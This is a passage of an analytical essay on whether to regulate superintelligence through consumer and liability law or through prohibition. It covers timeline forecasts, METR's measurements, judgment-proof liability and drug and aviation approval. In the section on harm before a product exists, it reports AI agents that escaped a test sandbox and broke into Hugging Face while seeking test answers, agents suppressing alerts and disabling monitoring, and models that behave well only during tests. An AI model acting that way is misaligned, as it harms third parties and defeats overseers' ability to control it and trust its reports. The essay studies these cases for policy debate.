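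Loi and colleagues sketch a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments then fail to coordinate, and humanity can't deal with existential threats. They think longtermists neglect such chains because a sudden takeover is easier to model. If they are right, some use rules also reduce existential risk, and the advocates' own arithmetic supports those rules. If a law protecting elections from AI manipulation lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an expected 830,000 lives on top of its ordinary benefits.

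This argument supports some consumer protections much more than others. Rules against mass surveillance or large-scale disinformation protect the institutions in the causal chain. A rule on automated hiring protects people from unfair treatment but is only remotely connected to the collapse of civilisation, so its supporters would do better to defend it as fair.

Advocates of a prohibition accept that ordinary AI can do terrible damage. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment, propaganda, surveillance and new biological weapons, and say that humanity can probably survive these but could not recover from losing control to a superintelligence. They add that halting the development of more powerful AI would also reduce many of these other dangers. Considering each harm separately does not answer Kasirzadeh's argument that harms survivable one at a time may not be survivable together. A halt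 would also leave existing systems in use, along with the surveillance and manipulation they already make possible, so anyone persuaded by her argument has a reason to want rules on how AI is used even if a prohibition passes.

The weight this argument deserves depends on how probable the accumulative path is compared with the decisive one, and nobody has good evidence on that. Loi and colleagues call their chain of events comparably plausible to misalignment as a route to collapse, but concede that showing how far longtermists neglect such risks would take empirical research. Their comparison is itself a rough estimate of the probability of something that has never happened, so critics who use it rely on the same kind of guesswork they object to in the case for a ban.

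## Whether superintelligence is close enough to regulate now

Advocates doubt that legislators have time to finish consumer bills before turning to superintelligence. They believe that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and that a law able to stop it would take years to write and enforce. If both beliefs are right, a legislature that settles everyday harms first may get to superintelligence too late, even if its members think superintelligence is the greater danger.

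In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, claims only that time is "plausibly short". He notes that the heads of AI laboratories expect AI that outperforms human researchers within one to four years. He hopes they are wrong, but says that neither he nor policymakers know that they are. This uncertainty could be enough to justify regulating now, provided that regulating too late is much worse than regulating too early.

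### How long a technology law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how slowly a major technology law can move:

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposed the act.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models of this kind, so legislators had to add them.
- **December 2023:** Negotiators reached a political agreement.
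- **August 2024:** The act entered into force.
- **February 2025:** The first prohibitions took effect.
- **August 2026:** The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began.
- **December 2027 and August 2028:** Companies must start to meet the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. These are the postponed dates given in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

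The EU AI Act's first prohibitions took effect almost four years after the law was proposed, and the last of its high-risk duties will take effect more than seven years after the proposal. Treaties can be slow too. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and entered into force four years after it was signed in 1993.

Legislatures sometimes act much faster after a shock that almost everyone recognises. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. But advocates want a law before superintelligence causes any comparable shock.

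### What METR's task lengths measure

The best-known evidence for short timelines comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then estimates each model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also publishes an 80% version. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model can keep running.

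The 80% horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and it has recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month around the end of 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in early 2029.

However, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it casts less doubt on the recent growth, because longer tasks are harder for AI above 30 minutes.

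METR has also had trouble finding hard enough tasks, and acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

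Those failures matter because developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If models stay poor at such choices, the task-length trend could continue for years without producing an AI that can run a research programme.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

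Recursive self-improvement would show up first inside the AI companies, and two of them have published evidence about it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to build a full automated researcher by March 2028.

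A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported agents' success rates on real work. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so OpenAI's "intern" still fails at about two-thirds of them. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. OpenAI cautioned that the rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

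The researchers nevertheless value these agents highly. A Russian report on the same post, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes a survey of 101 research staff, in which the median respondent said they would give up to 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power to keep their agents for three months. The staff still credited people with most of the core ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

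The evidence from Anthropic is more alarming and harder to check. METR staff worked inside the company from August to October and interviewed its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

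Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central finding. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the underlying index uses tasks that are easy to verify and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer.

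Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. If AI makes coding 12 times faster but an experiment still takes a week to run, the researcher may spend most of the week waiting.

### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to this debate's definition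 of superintelligence.

They reached these dates by several routes:

| What the method extends or models | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in models' "research taste" (their judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
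| The project's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The rough agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because they rely heavily on data about one company and a mistake in that data could move several of the dates together. As recently as August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the project now infers from METR's report. The old model may have been wrong, but so may the new estimate, which comes from evidence that outsiders can't see. Lifland and colleagues considered many explanations for the model's error and reached no strong conclusion.

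Their earlier forecasts show how much can depend on one assumption. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when AI would replace a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo cut one input, the 80% time horizon that such an AI would need, from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon was right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

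Others who worry about superintelligence are less sure of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year at under 50%, "but not so far under". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such near-term predictions outliers and reports that even people in the AI safety community mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

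### Evidence for later dates

If AI agents were already improving AI research in a self-sustaining loop, progress should speed up noticeably as the agents improve. At OpenAI it has barely sped up. The company measured its models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for frontier models since late 2024. Yet by October, OpenAI's researchers were using 11 times as much agent time as in May. The index may not yet reflect most of that increase, because new methods take months to reach a finished model. Still, the feedback at OpenAI does not yet look self-sustaining, and METR found that people were still directing the research at Anthropic.

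In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that well-known AI charts overstate what AI can do outside a benchmark. He used company data on real research work and found that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

If real-world ability grows as fast as benchmark scores, that 33-fold gap puts it only about 20 months behind, or about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important finding is therefore that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. Four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But if the slower growth continues, superintelligence could arrive many years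 later than forecast.

Some expert forecasts are much later still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panelist gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey's definition is demanding. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one could delay the date. But the AI Futures Project's milestone of beating top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding, so definitions explain little of the gap between the two forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating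 progress.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fall between these groups. In July 2026 their forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. Metaculus has its own criteria for that milestone, so the date isn't directly comparable with the others.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the current approach won't lead to superintelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text lacks the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. If he is right, success at mathematics and coding is weak evidence of how close superintelligence is. But a language model that could never become superintelligent might still help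 researchers discover a design that could, so his argument is more useful for deciding which kind of AI to watch than for estimating how long there is to prepare.

Other sceptics trust markets more than they trust people in the industry. Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators. One advantage of prices is that investors lose money when they are wrong. But investors can't easily price what companies hide, and some of the acceleration at Anthropic shows up only in models it has not released.

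### "AI as Normal Technology"

Hanania's phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest case for slow change. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and *diffusion*, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect diffusion to take decades, even though better methods can appear in months. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

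People who doubt that superintelligence is close expect AI to bring change even more slowly in dangerous settings than elsewhere. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give doctors and regulators good reason to wait for evidence before giving a more capable model more responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful concept for policy. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People became powerful mostly by building tools, and AI may extend human power in the same way. On this view, lawmakers should care less about whether a system outperforms people on cognitive tasks and more about what it can access and who can stop it. For example, a mediocre model that runs a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant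 one without access to money or machinery.

They therefore prefer *resilience* to restriction. Rules that limit powerful AI to a few trusted companies fail if one of them leaks a model, and they concentrate power in those companies. Resilience means strengthening many separate defences, such as patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures are useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2027, 2050 or never.

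*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI 2027 team and the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that many doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. More importantly, it argues that AI can speed up AI research without spreading through hospitals and factories. It only has to spread through a few laboratories, whose staff are eager to use it and face few rules.

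OpenAI's figures support both sides. Adoption inside the company has been extremely fast compared with the 40 years that factories needed. Its median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. But OpenAI's rate of progress has risen only slightly, which suggests that laboratories have bottlenecks too. The AI Futures reply rebuts the claim that diffusion must be slow everywhere, but it doesn't show that fast adoption produces runaway progress.

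Resilience also has a weakness if the advocates are right about superintelligence. Patching software works when defenders fix flaws about as fast as attackers find them, but it may fail against a system that finds flaws much faster and can look for other ways in.

The two groups later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together. They agreed that if companies built and deployed an AI able to do nearly everything people can within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. They disagree mostly about whether that will happen.

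### Regulating ten years early or one year late

A legislature can't wait for forecasters to agree, so it has to compare the risks of regulating too early and too late. The harm from regulating too early depends heavily on the kind of rule. A ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm if it came ten years early, because nobody could have built the banned system in those years anyway. A compute threshold could do much more harm, since it might stop useful models that pose no such danger. Legislators can raise a threshold later, but by then people would have gone years without better models, and some restrictions stay in force after the reasons for them are gone.

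Regulating superintelligence a year too late could be far worse than regulating it a year too early, but only if people lose control of it during the delay. If its makers can still switch it off, a late law can require them to do so, as with any other dangerous product. But a new law can't reverse the decision to build a system that already resists shutdown. The case for acting early therefore depends on the danger of losing control as well as on short timelines.

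The date also affects how much waiting matters. Suppose a law takes four years, so that work begun now finishes in late 2030. If the legislature spends five years on consumer harms first, it finishes in late 2035. The delay changes the outcome only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive between those dates. Three people with invented forecasts might see it like this:

| When they expect superintelligence | Before late 2030 | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Later or never |
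|---|---|---|---|
| Very soon | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| During the 2030s | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Around 2050 | 3% | 7% | 90% |

Someone with the middle forecast has the strongest reason to start work on an ordinary law now. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should doubt that a law that takes four years will help much and look for something faster. This reasoning fits the AI Futures Project's preference for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

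Even someone who expects superintelligence around 2050 might want to start work on a law now. With a 7% chance that waiting five years would make the law too late, starting now is worthwhile if not having the law in time would do at least 14 times as much harm as having it five years early. If the law had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the harm would have to be about 140 times as great. People who accept the advocates' account of the possible loss will think it is well above either threshold, while those who reject it have little reason to start so soon.

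thezvi argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. One such plan is a law that passes now but imposes its strictest limits only when AI reaches a stated level of danger. This would avoid years of unnecessary restriction, but someone has to notice when a company reaches that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard this can be. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached this view only because Anthropic chose to share private data. A regulator would need the legal power to demand the same access.

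## Why advocates think consumer law would act too late

A regulator enforcing consumer law usually demands a company's private records only after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026, for example, three months after its agents had broken into another company's computers. Consumer protection normally works in this order:

1. A company sells a product.
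2. The product hurts someone.
3. The victim or a regulator takes the company to court, which decides whether the company was at fault.
4. The company pays compensation or a fine, or recalls the product.
5. That company and its competitors make later products safer, so that they don't have to pay next time.

The lawsuits over ChatGPT have reached the third step. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, accusing the company of negligently designing and selling the chatbot (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harm to children and adults, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement to suicide (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections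 for children and would keep improving the model, so the lawsuits may be making later products safer before any court reaches a verdict.

Consumer law can deal with irreversible harm, such as a death, because other people survive to use it. If a teenager dies after using a chatbot, the parents can sue, a judge can order changes, and the next version may be safer for other teenagers. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a case, decide it or benefit from the changes. If people survived but permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, they might still have courts, but they couldn't enforce court orders against it.

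| Step | After a chatbot harms a child | After people lose control of a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing fault | The family or the state sues | Nobody is left to sue, or the verdict changes nothing |
| Compensation or fine | The company pays | The damage exceeds everything the company owns |
| Recall | The company changes or withdraws the chatbot | The company cannot switch the system off |
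| Safer later products | The next model has better safeguards | People may never get to build a next model |

Defenders of liability can reply that the fear of a lawsuit makes companies take precautions before anyone gets hurt. Factory owners fit guards to their machines because they would otherwise expect to pay for injured workers, and AI companies would likewise try to prevent a catastrophe if they expected to pay for it. This reply fails for extinction, because no company expects to pay damages once everyone is dead. For a disaster after which courts still function, the strength of the reply depends on how much the company could pay.

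### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Lawyers call someone *judgment-proof* if they can't pay all the damages they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this changes behaviour. Someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so they have no more financial reason to avoid that accident than to avoid one that does $30,000 of damage.

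Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can't lose more than $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion (1% of $500 billion), or 0.5% of the expected harm. A company worth $2 trillion would expect to lose 2% of the expected harm.

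In Shavell's model, the company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. The best choice for society as a whole minimises

x + p(x) × (damage)

while a company that must pay for any harm it causes, but can't pay for all of it, minimises

x + p(x) × (the company's assets).

When the damage is 200 times the assets, as in the example, the two answers can differ greatly. Shavell concludes, first, that companies will take on too many risky projects. The owners in the example would gain from building the model if it earned them $50 billion, even though the expected damage is 20 times as large. (Customers might also benefit, so the model could be worth somewhat more to society than it earns.) Second, companies will take too little care with the projects they choose. Halving the risk would be worth $500 billion to society but only $2.5 billion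 to the company, so its owners would lose money if they spent $20 billion to do it.

The type of liability also affects how much a company will spend on precautions. *Strict liability* makes a company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while a *negligence* rule makes it pay only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell found that judgment-proof companies behave better under negligence, because proper care frees them from liability. If halving the risk counted as proper care, it would save the company the whole $5 billion it expected to pay, so the company would spend up to $5 billion on the precaution instead of $2.5 billion. That is still only 1% of what the precaution is worth. To apply the rule, a court must also determine what proper care would have been, which is hard when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

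Executives have another reason to be careful, since they would die in an extinction too, and this may well influence them more than any lawsuit. But each executive would lose one life, while the risk extends to 8.3 billion people.

### Harm before there is a product

Consumer protection normally begins with a sale, but a company can hurt people while it is still developing a model. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. At least one of them was not yet on sale, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face discovered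 and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

The known damage was small. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that the agents reached five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's other models, applications or software packages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources as compensation. Although the attacker was known and the victim was obvious, he did not sue. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that he cited a lack of time and resources for a legal fight.

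The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI and outsiders have since identified similar attacks, including on code databases and on foreign government databases that held health information. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they were cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had made 27 of them public.

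OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. In April, a researcher at Anthropic challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message, and the model did more than it was asked. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by late September, though most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

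Several existing laws may cover the Hugging Face breach. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September, although the agents had not attacked LASST. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that it had diverted work and resources to respond to the incident. LASST also says OpenAI broke the state's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission.

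That word could be a problem for the lawsuit, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously. Losing that defence doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew, so the case may depend on what its staff could foresee. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

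A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it engaged in unlawful and unfair business practices by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents into other people's systems. The state also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

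California's lawsuit weakens the simplest version of the advocates' argument, because a state is using consumer law against a company for what it did before selling a product. But the state sued four months after the attack, and its case depends heavily on attacks that had already happened. California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the breach, since it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm.

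The possible fines also look small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court could count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI's profits from the conduct and an order to change its practices. The order would probably do the most for safety. The claim about misleading statements would do less, because a company could avoid it by openly admitting that its tests were dangerous, without making them safer.

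### Learning from warnings

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Afterward, it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening its controls on agents and spending much more on intervening quickly when a model misbehaves. It later paused the training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving.

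This is a serious argument for trial and error, and the incidents of 2026 give it some support. Current models have failed many times in ways that people survived and could study, whereas a common fear about superintelligence is that the first failure will also be the last. These failures are better news than a year with no visible ones, as long as developers act on them.

Trial and error made cars safer because even the worst crash killed only a tiny share of the population, engineers could examine the wreck, and the next year's cars crashed in similar ways. AI might not meet these conditions. OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim, and California alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research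 finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next, especially if the next one behaves well only during tests.

In July, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group EncodeAI, criticized OpenAI's first response to the attack as much too weak. He compared it with the response of Taylor Farms, a food company that withdrew its lettuce indefinitely when investigators had linked it to an outbreak of illness but had not confirmed it as the source. He thought OpenAI was admitting that the same thing might happen again and carrying on. Two months later, OpenAI began a broader pause in training. That was a better response to a warning, but the pause is voluntary and OpenAI can end it.

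### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Courts could also make companies pay for disasters that nearly happened. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that current American law on compensating victims isn't set up for catastrophes, because most of the expected harm from AI comes in scenarios where nobody could pay for the damage. He proposes extra punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that is associated with a catastrophic risk. For example, if AI agents broke into a company's database, the court would make their developer pay for the damage and also for the risk it had taken that something much worse would happen.

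Suppose the $500 billion company in the example also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss before any catastrophe. To make it bear the full expected harm of $1 trillion, a court would have to award $10 trillion after a near miss, which is 20 times what the company is worth. The court could collect at most $500 billion, so the threat of punitive damages would raise the company's expected payment from $5 billion to $55 billion. This is a large increase, but still only about 5.5% of the expected harm. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the court would need to award $100 billion, which the company could pay. Weil's proposal can therefore work well when the chance of enormous harm is fairly small, but not when it is as high as many advocates of prohibition believe.

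Weil also acknowledges, in a comment on his proposal, that liability can deter large incidents only if smaller and likelier ones are associated with them. He concedes that companies might learn to prevent the smaller incidents without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a developer could stop its agents from breaking into other companies by blocking every route out of the test environment, but leave the agents just as willing to break in. Weil responds that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both. Juries would find that connection difficult to estimate, and AI researchers probably would too.

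The Hugging Face breach seems an ideal case for Weil's scheme, since it did limited damage and may point to a much larger danger. Delangue didn't think it worth suing under current law, but the prospect of large punitive damages might have changed his mind, which supports Weil's proposal. American courts can't simply adopt the scheme, though. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that existing law usually requires a victim to prove negligence and allows punitive damages only in limited circumstances. He would prefer strict liability, which the law already imposes on people who use dynamite or keep tigers. In Shavell's model, however, companies that can't pay full damages take less care under strict liability than under a negligence rule that courts can apply. Strict liability makes more sense if courts usually can't tell what proper care would have been.

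Weil also wants companies to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to Harvard College (2026). Companies won't buy enough of it voluntarily. Full cover for the company in the example would cost at least $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth, and 99.5% of that premium would pay for damage the company could never have paid for itself. Making full cover compulsory would therefore stop the company from building the model. At a 0.01% risk, the premium would be $10 billion and the company could go ahead. In principle, compulsory insurance would prevent the riskiest projects and allow the others, without a legislature having to decide which is which.

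No insurer has $100 trillion, so the insurer couldn't pay the damages either. Insurance would also work only if insurers could see how careful each laboratory was. Shavell found that full compulsory cover leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and adjust the premium, but no care if they can't, because the insurer then pays for everything. To judge that care, an insurer would need at least as much access to a laboratory's private data as a regulator would.

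Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should just fill gaps until regulators take over. His case is strong for harms that a company can pay for or that are preceded by clear warnings. For other harms, he gives advocates of prohibition little reason to wait. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that courts could not sensibly hold a laboratory liable for pushing its rivals to move faster and take less care. This race is one of the things advocates most want to stop.

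### Approval before sale in medicine and aviation

Other industries face safety reviews before their products reach the public, as well as lawsuits afterward. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide that killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Today a company must also submit its plans to the FDA before it tries an experimental drug on people, and the agency can block the trial. Aviation regulators also approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and a prototype needs separate permission to fly.

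These agencies often prevent harm, as opponents of new AI laws can point out, but mainly because companies need permission first. Drug and aviation law put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as the Statement on Superintelligence would for AI. By contrast, California is claiming that OpenAI misdescribed its testing, which puts the state in a position like the FDA's in 1937, when officials had to act against a deadly product on the grounds that its label was misleading.

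Requiring permission to *sell* a model would still be too late for a case like Hugging Face, because OpenAI was only testing its models. Clinical trials and test flights are a closer comparison, since companies need permission for them while they are still developing the product. The equivalent for AI would be permission to train or test a model above some level of ability, which is a development rule. Shavell's remedies for judgment-proof companies likewise include safety requirements that a company must meet before it starts a risky activity. The example of medicine and aviation is therefore evidence for development rules in general, but it doesn't show that a ban is better than a licence.

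Copying these agencies would be hard for two reasons:

- **Nobody has an accepted safety test for superintelligence.** A drug company can give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers and stop if they fall ill. A developer can't safely run a small trial of a system if one failure is enough to lose control of it. If companies had to prove such a system safe today, none could, so the approval rule would act as a prohibition until the science improved. Advocates would welcome that, while critics would fear that a regulator could withhold approval indefinitely from a system that is safe.
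- **Regulators sometimes approve dangerous products.** Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification before two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, and killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet while Boeing fixed the design. Aviation can survive a mistaken approval because officials can act again after a crash. For superintelligence, approval might have to be right the first time, which calls for much stricter rules than aviation has.

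Shavell's analysis suggests that a licence might also permit projects whose expected harm exceeds their benefits, because a company that follows every safety rule doesn't pay for the risk that remains. This is an economic argument for regulating whether companies build superintelligence, as well as how carefully they do it. But Shavell also warns that blunt restrictions can exclude too many companies. Requiring chemical plant operators to own enough to cover the worst possible accident would shut out some who could easily pay for the harm they were likely to cause. A ban on advanced AI could similarly stop projects that were worth the risk.

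Florida is trying to use consumer law to obtain something close to a rule on AI development. In September it asked the court hearing its ChatGPT lawsuit to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that Bloomberg Law read this as a demand for prior authorisation, with a third-party safety review before OpenAI releases a new model. If the judge agreed, a state could restrain a laboratory before its next model hurt anyone, without a new statute. But the order would bind only OpenAI, whose spokesperson replied that the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A statute could bind every laboratory in the country, though legislators would first have to define what it forbids.

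## What a law or treaty against superintelligence would prohibit

A drug regulator has a drug to test. Legislators who want to forbid superintelligence must instead describe something that nobody has built. Their description has to be precise enough for a company to tell whether its next training run is legal, and for a jury to tell whether someone has committed a crime. Drafters have tried to define the forbidden system in three ways:

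- **By capability:** it outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.
- **By danger:** it could destroy humanity or take control away from people.
- **By proxy:** its training passed some measurable limit that tends to go with high capability, usually an amount of training compute.

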